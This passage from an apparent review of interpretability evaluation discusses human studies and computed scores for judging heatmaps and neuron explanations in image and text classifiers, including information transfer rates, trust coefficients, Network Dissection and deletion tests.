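Their main example used 1,024 film reviews and a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. Workers on Mechanical Turk read a review and chose "positive" or "negative". Some saw the plain text, while others saw three highlighted words that had supposedly influenced the classifier. LIME chose these words by its usual method, except that it deleted words instead of blacking out patches. A simpler method, COVAR, chose words whose presence tended to go with the predicted label across many reviews. Nine different workers judged each review, each under a randomly chosen condition (plain text, LIME or COVAR). Timing started when the worker clicked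 a button to reveal the text.

| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentiment | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Seconds per answer | 8.91 | 7.18 | 6.66 |
| Bits per second about the classifier's output | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Bits per second about the true sentiment | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |

We can roughly reproduce the last row from the first two. If people were equally good at recognizing positive and negative reviews, an accuracy of 78.0 percent would give 0.24 bits per answer. Dividing by 8.91 seconds gives 0.027 bits per second. With COVAR, 84.5 percent gives 0.38 bits, and dividing by 6.66 seconds gives 0.057 bits per second.

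The published rates are slightly higher because people weren't equally good at recognizing positive and negative reviews. With COVAR, they recognized 92 percent of positive reviews but only 77 percent of negative ones, so a "negative" answer was more likely to be right than a "positive" one. This difference adds a little information, and including it raises the two results to the published figures of 0.028 and 0.060.

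With COVAR, people's answers conveyed information about the true sentiment at roughly twice the original rate. Each answer carried about 1.6 times as much information, and people answered about 1.3 times as fast. The rate for the classifier's output rose to 3.6 times its original value. Since the speed-up was the same, the information per answer must have risen about 2.7 times, from 0.18 to 0.48 bits. The highlights brought people's answers closer to the truth, but had a larger effect on their agreement with the classifier's output.

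Schmidt and Biessmann ran a second experiment in which people sorted book descriptions into nine categories. COVAR raised the rate at which people gained information about the classifier's output from 0.156 to 0.189 bits per second, and LIME raised it to 0.179. In a separate control test, highlighting random words lowered the rate by 4.5 percent compared with no highlights, which suggests that the benefit depends on which words are highlighted.

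The two experiments show how difficult it is to compare different tasks in bits per second, although Schmidt and Biessmann hope the measure will make this easier. Without highlights, people chose the right book category only 62 percent of the time, but their answers conveyed information about the true category at almost six times the rate for film reviews, because a correct choice among nine categories conveys more than a correct choice between two. One remedy is to divide the mutual information by the entropy of the labels, as *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) does. By this measure, people's answers removed about 45 percent of the uncertainty about the book categories and 25 percent of the uncertainty about the film reviews. The gap is much smaller, though the two tasks still differ in how hard they are for people.

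### What a high rate can hide

The information transfer rate penalizes mistakes more than dividing time by accuracy does. In the earlier comparison, one picture gave 90 percent accuracy in 10 seconds and the other gave 75 percent in 6. The less accurate picture needed fewer seconds per correct answer, but the more accurate one had a higher information transfer rate, at 0.053 bits per second against 0.031.

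But a large enough difference in speed can outweigh a difference in accuracy. Someone who is right 75 percent of the time in 2 seconds conveys 0.094 bits per second. Someone who is right 85 percent of the time in 6 seconds conveys twice as much information per answer, but only 0.065 bits per second.

Researchers have used the same kind of rate for years in brain–computer interfaces, which let people control devices with brain signals. Jiménez and Rodríguez (2026), in *A Methodological Framework for Explicit Control of the Speed–Accuracy Trade-off*, studied devices that work out which picture or letter a person is attending to. The device gets more evidence each time the options flash, so choosing when to stop means trading speed against accuracy. Using recordings from 63 people, they compared stopping rules chosen for the highest information transfer rate with rules chosen by a weighted average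 of speed and accuracy. The rules chosen by information rate most resembled those that gave speed more than half the weight, usually between 0.7 and 0.8.

Calling this a bias assumes that equal weights would be neutral. That is debatable, because Jiménez and Rodríguez had to choose how to put speed and accuracy on a common scale. Their practical advice doesn't depend on that choice. They consider the rate suitable for a device that spells out words, where users can correct a mistake, but not for one that steers a wheelchair.

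The rate also makes more sense for a communication line than for a person studying a model. Engineers can make a fast but noisy line more reliable by using some of its speed to send extra symbols, which let the receiver detect and correct errors. A person who has misunderstood a classifier can't correct errors this way, because they will probably make the same mistake each time they answer the same question.

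In a balanced two-choice test, a person who always gives the wrong answer gets a perfect score for information, because anyone who knew this could reverse the answers and recover the model's output. Likewise, 20 percent accuracy gets the same score as 80 percent. This could matter if a heatmap used red for evidence in favour of a label and blue for evidence against it, and some participants read the colours backwards. If half of them did this and nobody made any other mistakes, each person's answers would contain one bit per trial, but the combined answers would contain none. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy as well, and say whether they calculated the information separately for each person.

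Calculating it separately requires enough trials. In 20 trials, a person who guesses blindly will usually do slightly better or worse than chance, and the standard calculation counts either result as information. It gives such a person about 0.04 bits per trial on average, more than the 0.03 bits for a true accuracy of 60 percent.

### Agreeing with a model without understanding it

In Schmidt and Biessmann's experiments, people didn't know that a model existed. They were trying to judge the review, and the researchers later compared their answers with the model's. A highlighted word such as "hilarious" can help a person decide that a review is positive without teaching them anything about the classifier, except perhaps that it used the same word.

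The highlights can also reveal the classifier's answer. COVAR looks up the classifier's predicted label, then picks words associated with it. If the classifier wrongly labels a sarcastic review positive, COVAR may highlight "masterpiece" and "unforgettable". A hurried worker who reads only those words will agree with the classifier, and the rate will rise. An experimenter could test whether the worker has learned how the classifier decides by removing the highlights, changing a few words in another review and asking the worker what label the classifier would now predict.

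In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) used the rate to compare highlighted words with highlighted sentences, but they calculated only the information about the true labels. They argue that this is more relevant to workplaces where a model helps people label things, and point out that their models were almost always right, so predicting the model's output and finding the true label were nearly the same task. People were more accurate with highlighted sentences and took a similar or shorter time. This is good evidence that the sentences helped people label texts. But because the models made so few mistakes, the experiment couldn't distinguish people who understood the models from people who worked out the labels by reading the texts.

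Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, used a model that made many more mistakes, correctly classifying faces as angry or happy only about 59 percent of the time. The 62 participants saw only the parts of each face that a heatmap method ranked most important, starting with 5 percent of the pixels and rising to 60 percent. They could answer "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know".

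Biessmann and Refiano reported accuracy and time separately. People answered quickly when they could see very little, because they realized they couldn't identify the facial expression. They took longest when about 15 percent of the pixels were visible, then sped up again once they recognized the expression. A single rate combining accuracy and time would hide the difference between answering quickly after giving up and answering quickly after recognizing the expression.

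People using guided backpropagation were the most accurate, but they also gave the model's wrong answer more often than people using the other two methods. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as a tendency to follow the model. Part of the reason may be that people using guided backpropagation chose "I don't know" much less often when little of the face was visible, so they had more opportunities to be wrong. Comparing only the trials in which people chose an emotion would help separate the two explanations.

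### The trust coefficient

Schmidt and Biessmann also wanted to detect people who follow a model too readily. Their trust coefficient divides the rate about the model's output by the rate about the true label:

$$T = \frac{I(X;Y_{\text{model}})/t}{I(X;Y_{\text{true}})/t} = \frac{I(X;Y_{\text{model}})}{I(X;Y_{\text{true}})}.$$

They interpret a coefficient above 1 as a bias towards the model, and one below 1 as a sign that people rely more on their own judgement. For the film reviews, the coefficient was 0.713 without highlights, 0.961 with LIME and 1.215 with COVAR.

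They say that the coefficient also captures how long people spend on their decisions, and that it should be low if people are sceptical and take longer when the model is wrong. But both rates come from the same answers and have the same average response time, so the time cancels. If everybody had taken ten times as long and given the same answers, the coefficient would have been the same. To detect hesitation, an experimenter could instead compare response times for reviews the model got right with those for reviews it got wrong.

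The coefficient is simpler to interpret when there are only two labels. If the model is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same. If it's wrong, a person must either give the true label or repeat the model's mistake. The coefficient is above 1 if people repeat more than half of the model's mistakes and below 1 if they repeat fewer than half, provided that both labels are equally common, mistakes are evenly spread, and people do better than chance.

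We can estimate this share for the film reviews. The published rates imply that people agreed with the classifier about 74 percent of the time without highlights and 88 percent with COVAR. If the classifier labeled 87 percent of these reviews correctly, as it did for the larger collection they came from, people repeated roughly a third of its mistakes without highlights, half with LIME and 60 percent with COVAR. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because a sarcastic review can mislead both people and classifiers. The increase with highlights is more worrying because the reviews and the classifier were the same in all three conditions.

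A coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy. A person who always copied the model would score about 2.3 if the model was right 87 percent of the time, but only 1.09 if it was right 99 percent of the time. A person who always knew the true label would score 0.44 with the less accurate model. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) describes a score of 1 as perfectly calibrated trust and a lower score as too much distrust. By that description, a person who always knew the true label would be far too distrustful.

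Miller's main objection is that the coefficient measures agreement, not reliance. Trusting a machine involves accepting some risk by depending on it, and Schmidt and Biessmann's workers couldn't depend on a classifier they had never heard of. Two people can give the same answers without either trusting the other, for example if both have read the same misleading textbook.

Miller's proposed fix is to give participants a new task after they have had some experience with the model and its explanations, and to hide both the explanation and the model's answer. Participants then choose whether to let the model answer or to answer themselves, with a small bonus at stake. The experimenter knows which tasks the model gets right, and so can count how often people rely on it when they shouldn't and how often they refuse its help when they should accept it. *Towards a Novel Measure of User Trust in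 XAI Systems* (2024) also counts trust in right and wrong predictions separately. These counts are easier to interpret than a ratio, but they still require true labels, which Miller notes are often unavailable or unreliable.

### Counting discoveries

Mutual information is only useful if the experimenter has a question with a fixed list of answers. People often look at a visualization without such a question. For example, an analyst might open a map of a network's activations just to see whether anything looks odd.

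Data visualization researchers faced this problem before most of the work on neural networks. *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations* (Saraiya, North and Duca, 2005) compared five programs for displaying gene activity. Its 30 participants had no set tasks. Each participant explored one of three datasets with an unfamiliar program, thinking aloud, until they felt they had nothing more to learn. The researchers filmed the sessions and counted insights, which they defined as individual observations about the data.

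A biology expert scored each insight from 1 to 5. "Gene A is high in experiment B" would earn 1 or 2 points, while an observation that suggested or tested a hypothesis would earn 4 or 5. The researchers also noted when each insight occurred, whether it was correct, and whether it answered a question the participant had written down beforehand.

Spotfire, a commercial program, produced the most insights and the highest total value. Another program, HCE, had the lowest total but was the best for the dataset that compared cells infected with three strains of influenza. It also produced five insights there that were unrelated to the participants' original questions, so a test built around those questions would have missed them.

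HCE was also the only program that led to incorrect insights. Saraiya and colleagues suspect that the two participants who had them either read the colour scale backwards or didn't realize that the program had rearranged the rows and columns to put similar ones together. The rankings are tentative because only two people used each combination of program and dataset.

Every 10 to 15 minutes, participants estimated what percentage of the possible insight they had gained. Among users of Spotfire and GeneSpring, the two programs with the most features, these estimates kept rising after people stopped reporting anything new. They may have been checking what they had already found, or seeing the same data in several forms may just have made them more confident. For a dataset on the disease lupus, Spotfire and a much simpler program gave people similar amounts of insight, but Spotfire's users felt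 they had learned much more.

Counting insights takes a lot of work, because somebody has to watch every video, decide where one observation ends and the next begins, and find an expert to judge the value of each one. Participants have to care enough to keep looking, and a talkative person may report things that a quieter one notices but doesn't mention. Adding up the values also treats five trivial remarks as equal to one important hypothesis. Smuc, Mayr and colleagues (2009), in *To score or not to score?*, add that studies of this kind define insight differently and measure different aspects of it, so a count of 12 may not mean the same thing in two studies.

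### Knowledge and its cost

In *The Value of Visualization*, Van Wijk (2005) tried to describe in general terms how valuable a picture is. In this account, a person starts with some knowledge $K_0$ and gains more while looking at images. How much they gain depends on the image, their perception and what they already know. For example, an American learns more from a map of the Dutch provinces than a Dutch person does.

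The value of the knowledge gained in one session is $W(\Delta K)$. Suppose $n$ people each use a visualization method $m$ times and take $k$ steps of exploration each time. The total profit is

$$F = nm\bigl(W(\Delta K) - C_s - kC_e\bigr) - C_i - nC_u,$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of developing the method, $C_u$ the cost for each person to learn it, $C_s$ the cost of preparing each session, and $C_e$ the cost of each step of looking and adjusting.

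Suppose a heatmap saves an engineer four hours of debugging per session. Preparing the data takes half an hour, and so does looking at the heatmap, which leaves a gain of three hours. Developing the software took 400 hours, and each of ten engineers needs five hours to learn it. If each engineer uses it in 20 sessions, the company gains $200 \times 3 - 400 - 50 = 150$ hours. If each uses it in only ten, the company loses 150 hours, even though the heatmaps are just as informative.

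The information transfer rate includes only a small part of these costs, mainly the time people spend looking and answering. It also doesn't measure how valuable the knowledge is, since one bit about whether a classifier has a dangerous fault counts the same as one bit about a film review.

Van Wijk's account also allows for negative knowledge, when a picture leaves people believing something false. Van Wijk drew the waves around a ship from simulated data and found a second set of waves at right angles to the expected ones. A researcher at the maritime institute said this was physically impossible. The extra waves came from how the software filled the gaps between data points. Mutual information can't represent this harm because it's never negative. A picture that misleads everybody scores zero at worst, and may score highly if it misleads them consistently.

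Nobody knows how to measure $W(\Delta K)$. Van Wijk describes a "strange paradox": people make pictures because they don't know what is in their data, but they can't tell whether a picture works without knowing what it should show. If an analyst sees no pattern in a map, the map may have hidden one, the settings may have been wrong, or the data may contain no pattern.

With a fixed question, the experimenter knows every possible answer and which one is right, so they can calculate how well people would do by chance and how much they missed. With open-ended exploration, nobody has a complete list of what there is to find, so ten discoveries could be nearly everything or almost nothing. Somebody also has to check each discovery afterward. For a neural network, this may require a new experiment, such as cropping the corner of a photograph to see whether the output changes.

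Van Wijk advises listing the decisions a picture should help people make, then estimating how much time the picture saves or what a wrong decision would cost. This works when someone has a decision in mind, such as whether to retrain a classifier, but it brings the evaluator back towards asking fixed questions.

An experimenter can keep some of the freedom of exploration by planting faults for participants to discover. For example, the experimenter could train several horse classifiers to depend on shortcuts, such as a source tag, a coloured border or a patch of grass, and train another without any planted shortcut. Participants would explore the heatmaps and report anything suspicious, without being told what to look for. The experimenter could then count how many shortcuts they found, how many they missed and how many of their suspicions were false. The result would apply only to faults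 the experimenter thought to plant, and a participant who noticed a real but unplanned fault would at first appear to be mistaken.

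## Replacing people with computed scores

People have tested only a tiny share of the units in image classifiers. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) wanted to compare all the units in 835 networks, more than 70 million in total. They estimated that testing every unit by giving people the two-choice test would cost more than a billion dollars. Their program scored the units in roughly 1,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

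A program also gives the same images the same score every time, while a unit's score from people depends partly on who takes the test. Researchers can recalculate a computed score after every small change to a network, so they might be able to train the network to score well.

Replacing people with computed scores saves much less when a researcher only wants to compare a few methods. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports that testing one heatmap method on one task with 30 participants costs about $50. At that price, a researcher choosing between six methods can afford to test them with people.

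Some computed scores estimate legibility, including formulas that predict which projections people prefer. Because these scores are predictions about people, an experiment can prove them wrong. Faithfulness scores, which researchers mostly use for heatmaps, measure how accurately a visualization reflects the model. A high faithfulness score may therefore be correct even if people learn nothing from the heatmap.

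### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, call a unit interpretable if it responds to the same parts of images that people have labelled with some concept. They combined several image collections in which people had marked objects, parts of objects and materials pixel by pixel. The combined collection, which covers more than a thousand concepts, also has labels for whole scenes and textures, and colour labels that a program assigned to every pixel.

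For each unit, the program records the activation at every position in every image and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5 percent of these values exceed. It then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold. If $M$ is this region and $L$ is the region labelled with a concept, the score is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|},$$

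where the sums run over the images. The numerator counts pixels in both regions, and the denominator counts pixels in at least one. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 5,000, and 800 pixels belong to both. The score is 800/5,200, or 0.15. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect, so a hundred dog detectors count only once.

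The score can't be high for a common concept, so a cutoff of 0.04 is less lenient than it seems. If the unit's regions cover 0.5 percent of the pixels and a concept covers 5 percent, the score can't exceed 0.1, even if the unit never responds to anything else. The eleven colour names share all the pixels between them, so an average colour covers about 9 percent, and a unit that responded only to that colour would score at most about 0.055. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cutoff changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Still, it would be a mistake to compare the scores of a colour unit and a lamp unit, because their maximum possible scores differ.

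Workers on Mechanical Turk checked the labels. For each unit, they saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. The network was AlexNet, an early CNN, trained to recognize places. The check covered only units for which workers had already accepted a human-written description.

| Layer | Accepted descriptions written by people | Accepted labels from Network Dissection |
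|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues say the last layer's labels are comparable to people's descriptions, though a gap of 20 points remains. They blame the poor results in the first layer on the collection, which has too few words for simple colours and textures. More generally, a unit gets a low score if it responds to something nobody has labelled, even if people would recognize that thing at once. The check also left out the units that people couldn't describe, so it doesn't show whether the score separates clear units from confusing ones.

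The score made it practical to run an experiment that would have been laborious with people. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units, chosen so that the rest of the network could undo the mixing and produce exactly the same outputs. The number of detected concepts fell by 80 percent. Two networks can therefore behave identically while their units differ greatly in how well they match human concepts.

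A good match between a unit and a concept doesn't show what the network uses the unit for. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that Network Dissection doesn't test whether removing a "lamp" unit would affect how the network handles lamps.

### Simulating the two-choice test

Klindt and colleagues used an interpretability index that needs no labels. It averages the similarity between the five images that activate a unit most strongly, so it is high if all five show striped fabric and low if two show cars and three show cats. They measured similarity mainly with LPIPS, which passes two images through a trained network and compares the activations.

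Klindt and colleagues used LPIPS to simulate a participant in the two-choice test, then compared its choices with those of real participants for four layers of ResNet-50. The simulated participant chose the query image that had the closest match among the nine strongly activating references. Agreement was better in the two earlier layers, where the AUROC reached 0.71, than in the two later ones.

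This tests the similarity measure but not the index itself. Klindt and colleagues then applied the index to an early layer of another ResNet-50, trained on a different set of photographs, where they had no human answers. Certain combinations of neurons scored higher than single neurons. This result is probably correct, since Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues later found a similar advantage in experiments with people. But a high index can mislead, because the top five images may resemble one another in ways unrelated to what the unit responds to.

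Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel improved the simulated participant and used its performance as the score. For each query image $q$, their program calculates $\Delta(q)$, the average similarity to the nine strongly activating references minus the average similarity to the nine weakly activating ones. With $q^+$ for the correct query and $q^-$ for the other, the probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\left(\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)\right)}}.$$

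The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The researchers set the constant $\alpha$, which controls the program's confidence, using 5 percent of the units that people had already tested. They measured similarity with DreamSim, a combination of several vision networks that its developers had adjusted to match people's judgments of which images look alike.

The score correlated at 0.80 with the human scores across the units that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had tested with people. The human scores were noisy because each came from only about 30 answers. The researchers simulated this noise and estimated that even a perfect program would reach a correlation of only about 0.82.

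Averages for whole networks correlated at 0.98, but the comparison had only 14 points, several of them from the same two networks in different settings. LPIPS did about as well on these averages, although its correlation for individual units was only about 0.5. So a score can rank networks almost perfectly and still be a poor measure of individual units.

The researchers also made predictions about units that nobody had tested. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then gave the two-choice test to 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on the randomly chosen units from the earlier study. The correlation was 0.85, though picking extreme units makes a high correlation easier to get. This is the best evidence so far that a program can predict how people will do on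 an interpretability test.

However, the program predicts success on this particular test and shares the test's faults. The formula gives credit for similarity to the weakly activating references, so the program can answer by elimination, as people can. The main results also used only the most extreme query images, so we can infer little about ordinary photographs even from a score of 0.95.

### Scores for 835 networks

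Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Human scores for natural exemplars had shown no such trend across nine networks.

Some of these differences may come from the test. When Colin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people could answer without informative references, the results for two networks differed by 6.4 points, more than half the range across all 835 networks. Nobody has measured this baseline for the other networks, so the exact ranking isn't reliable, although the broad trend is harder to dismiss.

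Within networks, wider layers tended to score higher. Later layers did too, apart from a dip near the beginning and a drop at the end. In some networks, a second group of units scored only slightly above chance. Differences between networks seem to come mostly from how many of these poor units they contain, because the best units are about equally good in all of them.

The average score of a ResNet-50's units was above chance before training began, when the units responded largely to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training photographs, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize.

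### Explaining and simulating features

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also used their score to check whether sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than the original units. For one GoogLeNet layer, the features scored about the same as the units, which already averaged 0.91. For a ResNet-50 layer, the average rose from 0.85 for the units to as much as 0.92 for the features.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, scored such features by adapting a method from research on language models. It asks whether an AI can describe a feature well enough for an AI to predict its activations from the description:

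1. A program finds the ten images that activate the feature most and divides each into a grid of 16 patches.
2. A captioning model describes every patch in words.
3. A language model reads the captions and activations for five of these images and writes a sentence explaining what the feature responds to.
4. The same language model then reads this explanation and the captions for ten new images, five of which activate the feature strongly and five of which the program picked at random. It predicts the activation of each patch on a scale from 0 to 10.
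5. The score is the correlation between the 160 predictions and the true activations.

One feature's explanation, that it responds to green vegetation, scored 0.76. Shuffling the captions reduced the average score across features from 0.35 to about zero, so the language model was using the captions to make its predictions.

The captions are also a weakness. If a feature responds to a slight curve that the captions omit, the language model can't identify it, and the feature will score badly even if people would see the curve immediately. The choice of language model also affects the score. The same autoencoder averaged 0.20 with the smallest model tested and 0.35 with a larger one.

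Chiaburu and colleagues gave people a simplified version of the task with two features, one for tree branches and one for water. They recruited 21 participants and excluded 5 whose explanations for both features were missing or very vague. The language model did better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. It also tended to do well on the same images as people. After the researchers set aside six images on which the features weren't active, the correlation across the other 14 was 0.62, but the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

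This study supports the method only weakly. The method is mainly for comparing features and autoencoders, but the study tested only two features, both easy to name, so it can't show whether the method ranks features or autoencoders as people would. The study also excluded participants who couldn't describe the features, and these people may have found the features unclear.

The researchers then compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 and did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations. The lack of a strong correlation with reconstruction accuracy isn't very worrying, because accurate reconstruction has little to do with clear features.

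More seriously, the score also disagreed with the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are, much as Klindt and colleagues' index does. Both are meant to measure interpretability. For the last layer of DINOv2 on photographs of birds, the explanation method gave the autoencoder's features a higher score than the original units (0.35 against 0.28), but the monosemanticity score was lower for the autoencoder's features (0.050 against 0.060). A researcher could conclude that the autoencoder had improved interpretability or reduced it, depending on which score they used. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to establish that features are interpretable.

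### Deletion tests

A deletion test measures the faithfulness of a heatmap. It assumes that if the heatmap has found the pixels a classifier depends on, removing them should quickly change the output. A program ranks the pixels by importance on the heatmap, replaces the top few with something neutral such as grey, and records the classifier's new score for the original label. It then does the same with the next few, and so on.

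Take a classifier that recognizes horses by a source tag, and two heatmaps of the same photograph, one highlighting the tag and the other the horse. The results might look like this:

| Pixels removed | Score for "horse", tag highlighted | Score for "horse", horse highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.78 |

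A lower average is better, so the test correctly favours the heatmap of the tag. Most people would probably expect the heatmap of the horse to be right.

A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's score may fall even if the missing pixels didn't matter. A version called ROAR retrains the classifier after each round of removal, so that it is trained on images with holes. But this changes the classifier. Once the tags are gone, the retrained classifier may learn to recognize horses by their shape and do just as well as before. The heatmap highlighting the tag would then look unfaithful, although the original classifier did depend on the tag.

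The replacement colour also affects the score. If the program replaces pixels with black, "removing" a black horse will hardly change the photograph. Colin, Fel and colleagues add that some heatmap methods use a replacement colour internally, and that these methods score better when the test uses the same colour. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines how this choice affects scores.

### Comparisons with human results

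Biessmann and Refiano also tested the classifier on the partly hidden faces they had shown to people. This was a deletion test in reverse, because it kept the pixels a heatmap ranked highest and hid the rest. A good heatmap should let the classifier recognize the expression from very few pixels.

People's accuracy clearly ranked the methods, with guided backpropagation first, layer-wise relevance propagation second, and the plain gradient (how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output) last. The classifier's accuracy didn't rank them consistently and was sometimes highest with the plain gradient. People were always right once they could see more than 45 percent of the pixels, while the classifier was right only about 60 percent of the time.

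The computed score couldn't have replaced the participants in this experiment. But the experiment doesn't show that the score mismeasured faithfulness, because participants were identifying expressions, not predicting the classifier's output. A method that traced the edges of the mouth and eyes would have helped them even if the classifier didn't use those edges. Each participant also saw only ten faces, and the classifier was often wrong even with the whole face visible, which makes it a poor guide to which pixels matter.

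In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested localization scores instead of deletion scores. Localization scores measure how well a heatmap matches a box a person has drawn around the object. The simplest, the Pointing Game, checks whether the heatmap's brightest point lies inside the box. Such scores are quick to calculate, but they assume that the classifier relies on the object, so a heatmap that correctly exposed the source tag would fail.

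The 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. For Grad-CAM on photographs of everyday objects and animals, the correlations between participants' accuracy on an image and the heatmap's localization scores were only 0.15 to 0.22. For Extremal Perturbation, and for both methods on photographs of dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

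These correlations probably underestimate the true relationship, because on average only about two people judged each combination of image and method. Suppose the true chance of a correct answer averages 80 percent and varies between images with a standard deviation of 15 points. With two answers per image, even a score that perfectly predicted that chance would correlate at only about 0.5 with the measured accuracy. The heatmaps also barely changed accuracy, so a score had little effect to predict. With everyday photographs, participants were right 72.4 percent of the time without a heatmap, 72.6 percent with Grad-CAM and 73.9 percent with Extremal Perturbation. The similar training photographs raised accuracy to 76.1 percent.

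Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a fairer test of whether faithfulness scores predict understanding, because their 1,150 participants had to predict the classifier's answers. Participants studied photographs with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new photographs without heatmaps, so they could not read the answers off the heatmaps. The researchers divided these participants' accuracy by that of people who had studied the same photographs without heatmaps, so a result above 1 means that the heatmaps helped.

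One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Another sorted leaves that most people can't tell apart. The third was a good general classifier, but it had mislabelled half of the photographs in the test.

| Heatmap method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Frequent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
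| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM was the best method for the huskies and wolves, raising average accuracy from about 62 to 82 percent, but the worst for the classifier's mistakes, where no method helped. None of the faithfulness scores seemed to predict when a method would be useful. Measures of how complex a heatmap was, or how hard it was to tell what it highlighted, predicted failures better.

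This makes sense if the heatmaps failed because people couldn't interpret them. A heatmap can correctly show that a classifier looked at a dog's head without showing what about the head led to the wrong label. Small differences in faithfulness may also have no effect on people. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, participants did about equally badly with heatmaps at two levels of inaccuracy. Six methods and three tasks are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the study doesn't support choosing a heatmap method by its faithfulness score alone when the aim is to help people.

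### Training for a high score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope that a version of their score suitable for training will help developers build more interpretable networks. But they warn that developers might produce networks that score extremely well and that people still can't understand, and that it could be dangerous to mistake a high score for real transparency.

The correlation with human scores offers little protection against this, because it comes from networks that nobody had trained to score well. In those networks, people tend to understand units whose top photographs look alike, but training could break this link. For example, a network could learn to make each unit respond most strongly to photographs with a particular background colour and behave quite differently on all the others. The similarity program and people would both match the extreme photographs easily, so only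 a test with harder queries would expose the problem.

The ResNet-50's score peaked early in training, so a developer who cared only about the score would have stopped after the first pass through the photographs and kept an inaccurate network. A developer therefore has to set a minimum accuracy as well, or decide how much accuracy to give up for a higher score.

Heatmap designers already optimize something close to a faithfulness score. Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that makes the classifier as confident as possible in its label, which is nearly what a keep-the-best-pixels test measures. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with dog breeds, people who saw its heatmaps were right 56.7 percent of the time, significantly less often than people who saw no heatmap (61.7 percent). Showing people similar training photographs lowered accuracy about as much, so the optimization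 may not have caused the drop, but it didn't guarantee a helpful heatmap.

A developer who trains with one score should evaluate the result another way, preferably by having people do a task that the score doesn't imitate. If several rounds of training raise the score but don't improve people's performance, the developer should stop using that score as a target.

### When to rely on a score

A computed score can replace people if its users have compared it with people on the same kind of picture, task and model. They should repeat the comparison when any of these changes. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel did this when they switched from natural exemplars to synthetic images, and the average computed scores for networks still correlated at 0.95 with human scores. But they had no human results for sparse autoencoder features, so their scores for those features are only a reasonable guess.

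Even moving to another layer can lower agreement, as Klindt and colleagues' simulation shows, so the comparison should include units from throughout the network. It should also match how people will use the score. A researcher who wants to find the clearest units in a layer needs evidence that the score ranks individual units correctly, not just a high correlation between network averages.

For a new network, a researcher could pick 40 random units, plus 20 with very high scores and 20 with very low ones, and collect about 30 answers for each unit. The random units show how well the score works in general, while the extreme ones are most likely to expose serious mistakes. The researcher should then estimate the highest correlation that the noise in the answers allows, to avoid mistaking disagreements between participants for errors in the score. This need not be expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt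 and Brendel paid their 236 participants $2.79 each, or about $660 in total, to check a score that they then used on 70 million units.
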